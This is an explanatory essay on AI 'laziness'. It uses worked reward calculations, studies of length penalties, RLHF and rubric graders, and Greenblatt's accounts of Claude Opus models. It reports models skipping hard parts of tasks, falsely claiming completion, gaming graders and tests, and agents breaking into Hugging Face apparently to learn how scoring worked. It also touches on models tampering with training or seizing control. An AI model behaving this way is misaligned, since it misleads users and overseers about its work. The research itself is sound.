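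Settings don't fully explain the behaviour. In the transcripts that Cherny read, the lack of reasoning explains why the model had not worked out the identifier of the code revision, but not why it invented one instead of looking it up or telling the user that it had not checked. At any effort level, how a model acts when it has not done the work is a habit from training.

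## What training rewards when graders cannot check the work

A model can learn to do less without anyone intending it if doing less scores better in training, either because effort itself lowers the score or because the grader cannot tell whether the model did the work. Two small calculations with made-up numbers illustrate when this happens.

### When giving up scores best

Suppose a developer trains a model on problems with definite answers. After *e* thousand tokens of reasoning, the chance that the model has solved a problem is

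a × (1 − exp(−e/10))

where *a* is the success rate it would approach with unlimited tokens, close to 1 for an easy problem and low for a hard one. A correct answer earns one point. A length penalty deducts 0.02 points per thousand tokens, whether or not the answer is correct.

More reasoning improves the average score as long as another thousand tokens adds more than 0.02 to the chance of success. That gain is (a/10) × exp(−e/10), which shrinks as the model goes on, and it reaches 0.02 when

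e = 10 × ln(a / 0.2)

| Highest possible success rate (a) | Best effort, in thousands of tokens | Success rate at that effort | Success rate at 16 thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 11 | 40% | 48% |
| 30% | 4 | 10% | 24% |
| 20% or less | 0 | 0% | 16% or less |

On the problem with a 30% ceiling, reasoning for 16,000 tokens instead of 4,000 would raise the chance of success by 0.14 but add a penalty of 0.24 points. At a ceiling of 20% or less, no amount of reasoning raises the chance of success enough to offset the penalty. Training then teaches the model to give up on problems it rarely solves, if it can recognise them. Giving up also leaves training with few successes to learn from, so the ceiling may stay low. Researchers have seen reasoning models write less once puzzles become very hard, which fits this account, though there are other explanations.

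The result depends on which answers are penalized for length. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a common formula in which only correct answers lose points for length and every wrong answer scores zero. The average score in the example then becomes a × (1 − exp(−e/10)) × (1 − 0.02e). Because *a* now multiplies the whole expression, the best effort is about 15 thousand tokens whatever the value of *a*. But hard problems usually also take longer. If progress on one is three times slower, the best effort rises only to about 20 thousand tokens, and the model reaches half of its ceiling instead of 78%. The paper reports that adding a length penalty to a reward for correctness often lowers performance, and it gives a mismatch between penalty and difficulty as one cause.

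GRPO, a widely used training procedure, can magnify a small penalty for length. The model attempts the same problem several times, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose two attempts both fail, one after 5,000 tokens and the other after 15,000, and the length penalty applies to wrong answers too. If their rewards are −0.1 and −0.3, GRPO converts them to +1 and −1, the same values it would give to one right and one wrong answer. A penalty a hundred times smaller would produce the same values. So on a problem the model never solves, even a tiny penalty pushes it strongly towards shorter failures.

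*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a harsher reward, giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a response that exceeds the length limit. If a model has a probability *q* of finishing correctly within the limit and otherwise exceeds it, continuing has an expected reward of 2*q* − 1. A quick wrong answer gets 0, so continuing is better only if *q* is above one half.

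### What length penalties did to reasoning models

Length penalties have often shortened answers without making them worse. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, trained reasoning models by giving a score of zero to any answer over a length limit. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small open model, their final training method shortened answers by over 70% without losing accuracy.

Liu and colleagues' first attempts lost accuracy, for reasons similar to those in the example. At the start of training, nearly half of the problems received no reward, mostly because all 16 attempts ran over the cap, so the model could learn only from problems it already solved quickly. Later, all 16 attempts succeeded on about 40% of the problems, and these easy problems dominated training. The model's answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the cap was 4,000. Liu and colleagues fixed this by discarding any problem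 on which all attempts scored the same. Answers then shrank quickly before growing again to fill the cap. They also loosened a limit in the training procedure that had blocked updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which a model uses when it switches to a different approach.

A penalty that ignores difficulty does the most damage on hard problems. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that a fixed penalty for every reasoning step severely lowered scores on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students. The paper's own method, which penalizes particular steps, reduced average length from 4,676 to 3,486 tokens at the same accuracy. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) reports shorter answers at almost the same accuracy on easy and medium problems. On hard problems, answers shrank less and accuracy rose.

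Several developers therefore weaken the length penalty on problems that the model seldom solves. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that estimates difficulty from the share of attempts that succeed. In the worked example, multiplying the penalty by *a* would make 16 thousand tokens the optimal effort on every problem. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) uses a similar rule for correct answers but penalises the length of wrong answers at a fixed rate. Unless that rate is zero, training still favours shorter wrong answers on problems that the model never solves.

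Setting a separate length limit for each problem can work less well in training than in theory. *The Halt Vector* (2026) examined 3,000 problems. Correct answers took about 2,300 tokens on easy problems and 7,400 on hard ones. With one length limit for all, about 52% of the problems provided no training signal. With separate limits, that fell to about 1%. But in training, the separate limits shortened reasoning by only 4.5%, compared with 5.9% for one overall penalty. Accuracy went from 81.3% before training to 83.0% with the separate limits and 80.3% with the overall penalty. These small differences may be noise.

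*RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that predicts search queries, points out that the model may be brief because the user's intent is obvious or because it guessed a popular query without using the input. A flat penalty on length rewards brevity in both cases. Under continued pressure to be brief, the model dropped its reasoning faster than it learned to base its predictions on the input.

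Sometimes a model is right to stop without answering. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested models on questions that lacked necessary information. Training with a length penalty made them better at recognising that they should not answer, although training on accuracy alone also helped. On answerable questions, the plain length penalty lowered the share of correct answers by 9 percentage points, while a more careful reward for efficiency lowered it by 3 points.

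Most of these experiments use mathematics problems with checkable answers, so a model that cuts its reasoning too short loses reward. Long tasks with many parts rarely have such a check, so a length penalty can favour something worse than a short answer.

### When a false claim of success pays

In the second example, a model has a long task and a grader who accepts or rejects the result. Acceptance earns one point. A full attempt has 0.20 points deducted for the tokens it uses, and the grader accepts it 80% of the time. The model can also skip the hard parts, which lowers the deduction to 0.08, and then either claim to have finished or admit what is missing. The grader catches a false claim with probability *c* and accepts an honest admission 30% of the time.

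| What the model does | Cost | Chance of acceptance | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts everything | 0.20 | 80% | 0.60 |
| Skips the hard parts and claims success | 0.08 | 1 − c | 0.92 − c |
| Skips the hard parts and says so | 0.08 | 30% | 0.22 |

Skipping work and claiming success scores higher than making the full attempt if the grader catches less than 32% of false claims. Admitting the skipped work scores higher than hiding it only if the grader catches more than 70%. So when a grader catches half of all false claims, an able model scores higher by doing the work, but a model that has already skipped something still scores higher by hiding it.

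The task's difficulty matters as much as the grader. If the grader accepts full attempts with probability *s*, skipping the work earns more reward whenever *c* is below 1.12 − *s*. For a model whose full attempts are accepted half the time, the threshold for *c* is 62%. Graders have to be strictest on the tasks the model finds hardest, which are often the hardest to grade.

Raising the reward for honesty helps, but it can also discourage full attempts. If the grader accepts 60% of admissions, admitting the gap earns 0.52, and a false claim earns less than that once the grader catches more than 40% of them. But the model whose full attempts succeed half the time earns only 0.30 from them, so training now rewards it more for skipping the hard parts and saying so. Deducting a further 0.5 points for each false claim the grader catches lowers the two original thresholds from 32% and 70% to about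 21% and 47%, but a grader who makes mistakes risks penalizing honest work too.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a case to Nolan (2026, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*) that matches the middle row of the table. A user gave Claude Code 80 files to check and repair. It said it had done all 80 and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, and one failure can't show what training rewarded. However, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has described similar false reports from Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

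### Human graders and the look of quality

Early preference training made answers longer, the opposite fault to that of a length penalty. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the usual preference training, in which a reward model stands in for the graders, on three sets of preference data. The sets covered general questions, technical questions and conversation. Answers became longer on all three, increasing from 100 to 230 tokens on the general questions.

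"A Long Way to Go" tested how much of the improvement from training came from longer answers. When answers of similar length from before and after training were compared, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on general questions. On conversation 27% remained, and on technical questions 53%, though the technical answers had started out close to the length limit. The paper then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting answers to those of the untrained model 56% of the time on general questions, compared with 58% after ordinary training. On conversation and technical questions, length-only training did slightly better than ordinary training.

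Length was not the only factor, because picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model did worse on all three sets. The judges were language models, which may themselves favour long answers. But on the general questions, the reward models had learned little besides a preference for length. Their accuracy there fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, when Singhal and colleagues balanced the training data for length.

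Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon who is not an author of that paper, told Nolan that this bias led indirectly to laziness. He said human reviewers took longer answers to be more thorough, so models learned to write more. Because long answers are expensive, developers began to reward concision, and when they overdo it, models quietly do less than users asked. Yoshua Bengio said in the same article that developers train models to solve problems without too much computation "for obvious economic reasons", and that this implicit goal can conflict with what the user wants. He also described a sort of laziness known as reward hacking, where a model takes the easiest route despite its instructions and may then cover it up. He considers it a side effect of misalignment, which is model behavior that developers or users did not intend.

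Both accounts fit the worked examples. A model might skip work because of pressure to be brief, and hide that it did so because the grader judges by appearance. But neither man offered evidence about how a particular company trained a particular model. Reading only 11 of 80 files could also have other causes, such as a limit in the harness.

A direct test needs people who grade under time pressure and a separate record of which work is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used both. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to judge it. In the other, it wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes and could run their own tests. The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a general reward model based on Chatbot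 Arena votes and another with a reward model made for the task.

| Task and training grader | Change in human approval | Change in correctness | Wrong outputs that people approved, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | Little or none | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | Little or none | 41.0% to 65.1% |
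| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | Little or none | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they had not become careless. But the programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions, and more often passed the evaluators' simple tests while failing the full set. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

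The result is weaker than it looks. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the original code cut each story off after 482 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward models received none of the story. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the version that used the general reward model, with full stories, a newer model and room to reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original, it had stayed at around 50%.

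When the researchers reintroduced the missing-text problem but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and did not fall as the reward rose, so the newer model or the room to reason also made a difference. They did not repeat the human study or retrain on the other two versions. In the programming task, the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

*Is the evidence in Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans*, a longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes the original team's reply that truncation is common in training software and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. The second point is reasonable for the grader but doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training. It is closer to the far end of the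 second worked example, where honest work can hardly succeed and the grader cannot check, so the only thing left to improve is how convincing the answer sounds.

### Model graders with checklists

For open-ended work, developers now often have another model mark each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that request. This should make it harder for an answer to pass on general impression alone. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) tested this on medical and scientific questions. They trained the same small model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models then re-marked the answers against the same rubrics.

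With the weak grader, the training score rose steeply while the stricter panel's score levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the grader had newly marked as met were judged unmet by the whole panel. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% over the run with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

Checking the grader before training would have given little warning that the model would learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. On the untrained model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on only 10.3% of all criteria, though that figure isn't directly comparable with the share of newly won credit. In the second worked example, *c* would also tend to fall during training, because the model would learn which omissions the grader misses.

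In about a third of the 53,447 mistakes, the grader gave credit for a criterion with several parts even though one part was missing. A grader that accepts a diagnosis without the explanation the rubric also requires rewards incomplete work. Lists that were too short, like the twelve plants, accounted for only about 3%.

A better grader solved only part of the problem. After training on medical questions with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without a rubric, the same kinds of judges preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

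Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics are at fault. About 90% of the points rewarded an answer for including something, and only 9% were for being correct or for leaving out what did not belong. It is easier to list what a good answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. It added words where the rubric gave points, so it was not lazy in the sense of writing too little. The evidence that the rubrics caused this is a correlation, the final judges were also models, and the researchers ran each setting only once.

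Researchers have proposed several repairs. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out random criteria at each training step to keep the model from adapting to a fixed list, and uses a stronger grader to check for a growing gap. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that such measures don't fix faults in the rubric itself, and tries to repair them before training starts. Leaving out criteria at random, for example, can't add a criterion that the rubric lacks. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell when to stop training without an outside grader. They measured how much the model's answers still changed when it could see the rubric, and this difference stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's score peaked.

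### Pay for what the employer can measure

Economists have studied this problem in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers a worker with several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each, and pay rises with the measured results. If the burden on the worker depends only on total effort, and not on how it is divided, paying more for measured results on one task draws effort away from the others.

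Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores might work harder, but they might also neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. A factory worker paid by the piece may make more pieces of lower quality or mistreat the machines. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's time. In some cases a fixed wage is best, even though the employer could measure part of the work accurately. A fixed wage relies on workers doing some of the job without being paid for each part of it.

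The rubric experiment has a similar pattern, with completeness in place of test scores and accuracy in place of curiosity. But the comparison with a trained model fails in several ways.

The theory assumes that workers find effort burdensome, so more effort on one task means less on another. A model has no such reason to limit its effort unless the developer adds one, for example with a length penalty. Without one, careful work on one part of a task need not reduce the work on another, at least until the token budget runs out. In the rubric experiment, accuracy fell for a different reason, since adding claims to an answer creates more chances for error.

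The second difference is risk. In the main version of the theory, workers dislike pay that varies with luck, so employers must pay them more to accept strong incentives based on a noisy measure. A model needs no compensation for a noisy grader. Random grading errors slow training, but they tend to cancel out over many attempts. Consistent errors, such as always giving credit for half-met criteria, are the harmful ones. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that their argument does not require risk aversion, so this difference matters less than the first.

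Workers can change their behavior when their contract changes, but rewards in training change a model's weights, and the resulting habits remain after the rewards stop. The closest equivalent to a fixed wage would be to give every answer the same score, which would leave the model with the habits it already had. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the others to another. With a single model, training on the measurable tasks changes the same weights that the model uses for the other tasks.

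### Work that a program can check

The best remedy is to train on tasks where a program checks the result, so that persuasive writing earns no reward. Liu and colleagues relied on such a check to cut tokens by 70% without losing accuracy. Wen and colleagues also retrained their programming model with a reward for passing all the tests, about 34 per problem. The model's programs were correct more often, and the increase in wrong programs that people approved was much smaller.

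But the model that learned to mislead people was also trained with a program as its grader. The program ran only the two simplest tests for each problem, because the human evaluators wrote about that many themselves. How well a check rewards real work depends on how much of the work it covers, and for most software nobody has written tests for everything that matters. A check on the final answer also gives full marks for a lucky guess.

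Tests of the code don't check what the model says about it. According to Nolan, OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its programming agent Codex sometimes claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks. In one case, the task was to change code that did not exist. An honest attempt at an impossible task can't pass, so if the grader reads only the final message, the model can score only by falsely claiming success.

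A capable agent may also target the check itself. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to Nolan, OpenAI believed the agents were looking for the test answers, while METR concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scoring worked. On either account, the agents put a great deal of effort into something other than the task they had been set.

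A program could count from the log how many of the 80 files the agent opened. Training on that count would reward an agent for opening every file, whether or not it used the contents. A better check would be to hide a known fault in one randomly chosen file. An agent that reads only 11 of the 80 would miss it 86% of the time, which is above both thresholds in the second example. The developer can repeat this check easily, but it tests only for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant.

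## Unfinished work that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 reported as finished

Few users plant faults to test an agent, so most depend on its final report. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, who had mostly been working with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, described how often such reports misled him.

### What he asked for and what he got

Greenblatt gives the models harder and vaguer tasks than most people do. Some are research projects, and others are large jobs that he leaves to a group of agents, with one planning the work and the others carrying it out. In one of the smaller projects, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". He told the model it was working on its own and should be thorough, but it often skipped substantial parts of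 the project and didn't mention this at the end.

The model usually skipped the harder parts, where it was more likely to fail and no simple program could check the result. Its final messages listed everything it had done, sometimes with check marks. If it mentioned a gap at all, it usually did so in a section on limitations, in wording that hid that it had simply left the work out. When an AI reviewer pointed out missing work, the model might call the gap a documented limitation, leave it for the future or blame a lack of time, although there was no deadline. Yet when Greenblatt asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it had not.

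The models also failed to report mistakes. A model ran a script to set up some new computers, received errors showing that the script had failed, and reported that the job was done. In another project, the models wrote questions that should have taken several steps of reasoning but revealed the answer to one of the steps. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a tidy sample without comment. It pointed out the flaw as soon as he asked if there were any issues.

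A user could more easily accept a false report about Greenblatt's research projects than the one in Stuart Russell's story, which Nolan published. Claude Code opened only 11 of the 80 files in Russell's story, which anyone can check by counting, while judging Greenblatt's projects takes more expertise.

### A refactoring that left the old code running

Greenblatt's most detailed example is a refactoring, or reorganisation, of a program's code. He wanted Opus 4.5 to make the code asynchronous, so that the program could work on one job while another waited. He also wanted to be able to interrupt the program at various points.

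The model first listed the changes it planned to make and noted that it should test them. It then wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its final message, the model described an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. This was accurate, but it made the missing work sound like a design decision.

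Greenblatt tried a few things, and they did not work. He asked the model how the new code operated, and its explanation still left out what was missing. It answered no only when he asked whether it had carried out the refactoring. He then told it to remove the old versions and make everything asynchronous. It did part of this and again stopped without reporting that some was left. He had to prompt it several more times to check its own work.

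He suspects that the existing tests discouraged Claude from removing the old code. The tests called the old functions, so finishing the job meant changing the tests or letting them fail. Training may have penalised both, since models sometimes cheat by editing tests. Leaving the old code in place avoided both.

### Looking successful and barely trying

Greenblatt calls the general pattern apparent-success-seeking, a learned tendency to appear to have done well, even when that means doing worse. He guesses that training rewarded many separate habits that make work look good, and that the models then make excuses for these habits in their reasoning. He doesn't think the models have a secret plan.

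A model that reports unfinished work as finished may still work hard. Opus 4.6 cheated more often than Opus 4.5, and Greenblatt saw it cheat well over half the time on some kinds of very difficult task. For example, a model writing a software exploit may reasonably simulate some steps while it works on others, but models sometimes presented mostly simulated results as complete successes.

He separately writes that the models "seem to barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks, where a program is little help in judging the result. He thinks this has partly different causes. The evidence is also weaker, because he reports an impression and gives no detailed example like the refactoring. A poor essay may be the best the model can write, rather than a sign of low effort. He relied on Opus 4.6 more than usual in writing the post, so he presumably found it somewhat useful.

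### Checklists, reviewers and smaller tasks

Greenblatt first told Opus 4.5 to work thoroughly and overcome its bias toward stopping early, but it often didn't follow these instructions. He then gave it a checklist to complete before finishing, and had it start another copy of the model to review the work. Opus 4.5 would go through part of the list, fix a few problems and skip the rest, so he made it return to the top of the list each time.

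Greenblatt also used a program that kept the session open until the model wrote a sentence promising that it had completed the checklist. Sometimes the model wrote the sentence without having completed the checklist. He calls this clearly a lie, although he writes elsewhere that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in an obviously intentional way. Setting a budget gave the model another excuse to stop, so he recommends setting it higher than one otherwise would.

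A separate planning agent helped by splitting the job into smaller tasks, inspecting the results and reassigning any missing work. A new agent starts with none of the previous agent's long history. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist did more harm than good, because the model spent too long on unproductive steps. Greenblatt settled on a shorter list with outside checks.

The reviewers were useful but easily misled. They assessed straightforward work reasonably well if told not to trust the existing descriptions of it. But when a model started its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a softer review. A persuasive write-up occasionally misled even a reviewer that was looking for the exact kind of cheating that had taken place. Runs that involved cheating also looked better than those that didn't, so reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to actual progress.

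Greenblatt estimates that the measures he designed for these problems resolved about 80% of one part and 50% of another. They also made the work slower and the results more bloated.

### Low effort or lack of skill

These measures partly worked without any change to the weights, which is good evidence that the models could do more than they did by default. So this was underelicitation, whether the cause was a habit of stopping or difficulty keeping track of a long job.

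The models' admissions are weaker evidence. A model that says "no" when asked if it has finished may have known about the gap all along, or it may have looked for one only because of the question. It may also take the question as a hint that something is missing. Greenblatt noticed that when he asked a model to look for issues, it sometimes assumed there must be one. A fair test would ask the same question after finished and unfinished jobs and compare how often the model says "no".

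Greenblatt grants that some failures may come from a lack of skill. In the refactoring, the model fell short even after he told it exactly what was missing. He also expects far fewer problems for people who do ordinary programming and stay in close contact with the model. His account rests mainly on his own heavy use of the models at the limit of what they can do, though he also drew on other people's impressions. He can't cleanly compare the two models, because his work changed around the time Opus 4.6 came out.

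He writes that he would consider a human colleague who behaved like this pathologically dishonest, but he accepts that the comparison has limits. One limit is that a colleague who repeats a false report after being corrected is ignoring the correction, whereas a model in a new session usually has no record of it.

### Guesses about the cause

Greenblatt mainly suspects that graders did not notice skipped work. On tasks that are hard to check, an obvious failure lowers the reward, while a silent omission may not. Under the earlier reward calculation, a model can then earn more reward by falsely claiming success. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less but is also less competent at loosely specified tasks. He speculates that Anthropic trains its models more on work that is hard to grade, which would make them better both at that work and at fooling graders.

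A length penalty could also have taught the models to finish early. Or they may have learned to avoid running out of context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When context runs low, a harness can replace the earlier part of the session with a summary. If the harness used in training did this badly or not at all, a long attempt could have failed only because it ran out of context, and stopping sooner would have scored better.

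Opus 4.5 has a context window of 200,000 tokens and often stopped just before filling it. Opus 4.6 has a window of a million tokens but tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. If the limit were the only cause, Opus 4.6 should have continued for longer. Perhaps it learned when to stop from shorter training sessions, or perhaps the amount of work already done itself makes it more likely to stop.

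Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes a case in which the model may have stopped early because it mistakenly treated its token budget as used up. A user asked for an exhaustive search of a knowledge base. Mythos 5 made one tool call and declared that there were no relevant papers, with 2.43 million tokens left. When researchers used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into words, the translation mentioned an exhausted token budget. In another long session, the translation mentioned tiredness at the points where the model decided to wind down. The model's own text contained neither reason. The tool's translations sometimes contain fabrications, and two sessions of a later model can't establish why Opus 4.5 stopped.

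Greenblatt presents all of these causes as guesses, since he had only the models' behaviour to go on.

### What Anthropic's tests measure

Greenblatt saw worse behaviour than Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had led him to expect. He thinks this is partly because his tasks were unusual and partly because Anthropic improved its models on its own measures. Commercial incentives or other biases may explain the rest.

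The next cards included tests of similar behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, and the one for Mythos 5, from June, report these results:

| Test | Earlier models | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising work that contains failures | Mythos Preview left them out 27.6% of the time | Left them out 3.7% of the time | Slightly worse than Opus 4.8 |
| Reporting results from flawed data | Opus 4.5 was especially prone to giving bad numbers | Never gave false numbers | Found every flaw, but described them less clearly |
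| Tracing misleading code | Opus 4.7 was wrong 25% of the time | All correct | One wrong answer |

The test of summaries comes closest to Greenblatt's complaint. Researchers gave each model the record of a coding session in which something had gone wrong, such as a failed test or a missing feature, and asked it to summarise its work. They didn't ask about problems, and some requests praised the work first. Anthropic describes the improvement from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.8 as fivefold, but the two percentages it reports imply an improvement of more than sevenfold.

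These percentages do not measure how often a model misleads ordinary users. Anthropic chose sessions in which an earlier model had given a misleading summary. The model under test had not done the work itself, and the sessions were shorter than those in which Anthropic has seen the problem in practice.

In one of the flawed datasets, 2 of 42 people had no recorded age, and the existing code counted them as age zero. This lowered the average from 37.0 to 35.2. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user. Mythos 5 kept the zeros and called them a "convention", although it mentioned that they skewed the result. A busy user would be more likely to overlook the flaw in Mythos 5's answer.

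Anthropic calls these "toy" evaluations and warns that they are less predictive of behaviour in long sessions, where such failures are most likely. Greenblatt also objects to fixed tests because the behaviour he describes appears at the limit of a model's ability, so a test that challenged Opus 4.5 may be too easy for its successors. A model that gets a perfect score on a small program may still leave a refactoring half-finished in a large one.

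Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Opus 4.8*, lists honesty among the model's most prominent gains. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.8 is its most honest AI model yet*, Anthropic says Opus 4.8 is about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that many of the evaluators are models from the same family as Opus 4.8 and may share its assumptions. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4.8 gives better marks to work that carries Claude's name and found no measurable bias. That test only covered favouritism, so evaluators could still miss the same flaws as the model they are judging.

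The cards also contain some support for Greenblatt's explanation. Early in training, Opus 4.8 sometimes speculated about a grader when the task didn't mention one. For example, while adding a post to a business's scheduling tool, it listed what the grader would probably check. Anthropic concluded that the model, at that stage, seemed to put "the appearance of task success over actual task success". Anthropic found no clear examples of such explicit reasoning about graders in the finished model.

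Anthropic also tested whether awareness of the grader affected how a version of Mythos 5 behaved. This awareness grew during training on coding tasks where the model could exploit its grader. When researchers weakened the internal pattern associated with being graded, the model was less likely to flag minor decisions, advertise its good conduct or declare that it had followed the instructions. Its training reward also fell, so training had been rewarding the model partly for how it presented its work. The solutions themselves changed little, and the experiment did not show that awareness of a grader makes a model skip work.

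### Nobody to report failure to

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a speculative essay from 2026, proposes other ways training could go wrong. In some training tasks, a model that runs out of ideas may have nobody to tell, whereas a programmer could go back to the client. Admitting defeat would then never earn a reward, while carrying on occasionally would, even if only by cheating.

Developers can add training tasks that reward the model for admitting failure, for example when the file in the request does not exist. But if all of these tasks are short, the model may learn to admit failure only early on, and never after hours of work. Suppliers of training tasks may also disagree about when a model should ask a question or give up. Without a consistent rule to learn, the model may just keep working.

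This would explain why a model that is stuck claims success, and perhaps why some users constantly get false reports while others see hardly any. It doesn't explain early stopping, because a model trained this way should learn to keep going. The author admits having no direct evidence that simulated users are often careless or inconsistent.

The essay's other explanation could hold even if graders never rewarded cheating. Anthropic's researchers have found that when a model keeps failing at a task, an internal pattern resembling desperation becomes active and makes cheating more likely. Models learn most from problems they usually fail, so this pattern may be active during much of their training. Rewarding a rare honest success could then strengthen the pattern along with the solution. Greenblatt, too, writes that Opus 4.5 sometimes behaved as if desperate to exit, though its tone stayed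 calm.

The essay describes an experiment that makes this more plausible. Researchers told a model that it could write code to fit incorrect tests, then discarded every solution that did so. They trained a model on the remaining solutions, leaving out the permission to cheat. It still cheated far more often than it would have without that training.

If the same thing happens in ordinary training, even a grader that catches every false claim would not fully solve the problem. Greenblatt is also unsure how much of the problem would remain if developers perfected the rewards. He thinks four to ten people could probably find the cause in a month or two by studying 10% to 20% of a developer's training tasks.

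### Training on real work

Developers could also train models in the environments where people use them. If a user complains that half of a refactoring is missing, the complaint can lower the model's reward, whereas a grader with ten minutes might not have noticed the gap. Some work also becomes easier to judge with time, such as a business plan whose predictions can later be checked. Greenblatt thinks this kind of training could reduce low effort, apparent-success-seeking and the more obvious cheating.

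But it would also make the reward depend on what people find out over a longer period. A model that hides a gap from a grader has to keep it hidden for only a few minutes. If complaints can affect the reward for months, hiding the gap is harder, so the model has more reason to do the work. It may instead learn to care about whether anyone ever discovers the gap, and to influence what they find. Greenblatt's more extreme example is a model that learns to tamper with the code that trains it. He worries that much more capable models could eventually seize control to secure the approval they had learned to pursue.

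Training on real sessions also weakens a common protection called inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that exploiting the grader is allowed, so that it is less likely to learn to cheat without permission. A developer can't easily put this message into a real customer's conversation. Adding it afterwards means training the model on replies it wrote without seeing the message, and Greenblatt expects this to work less well.

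### Giving the model its score in advance

Another proposal is to give a model the high scores it may want, since they are easy to give. The developer promises it nearly the full score for each task, unless it is caught undermining the developer's control, and adds a small bonus for good work. The developer doesn't have to apply the resulting training update to the released model. The model then has little to gain from hiding unfinished work, so it may be more honest, and any genuine wish to help may have more influence.

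The model may also try less. Suppose it receives 0.9 points regardless of the quality of its work and can earn another 0.1 by doing well. Fooling the grader and finishing the job now each gain it at most 0.1 points instead of a full point. If it has also learned to save tokens, that bonus may be too small to keep it working. Further training could restore the effort, but it might also make the model care more about the bonus, so that the guaranteed 0.9 points no longer satisfy it.

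The proposal also depends on the model having such a desire. In a small trial, Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own, which is weak evidence either way. If Greenblatt is right that the behaviour comes mostly from a collection of habits, promising a high score might not change it much.

### Forecasts for April 2027

Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that within a year the problem will be greatly reduced, or at least no longer one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will be virtually gone. Both forecasts are for tasks that are as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6. He is more confident that models will stop quitting early for no good reason than that they will stop overselling their work. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely continue on work that even experts struggle to judge.

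The evidence since April is mixed. Anthropic's tests show a large improvement with Opus 4.8, then a slight decline with Mythos 5. The June card also includes a case in which Claude said it had tested its work end to end when it had not. Greenblatt had noticed that the earlier models avoided this kind of testing.

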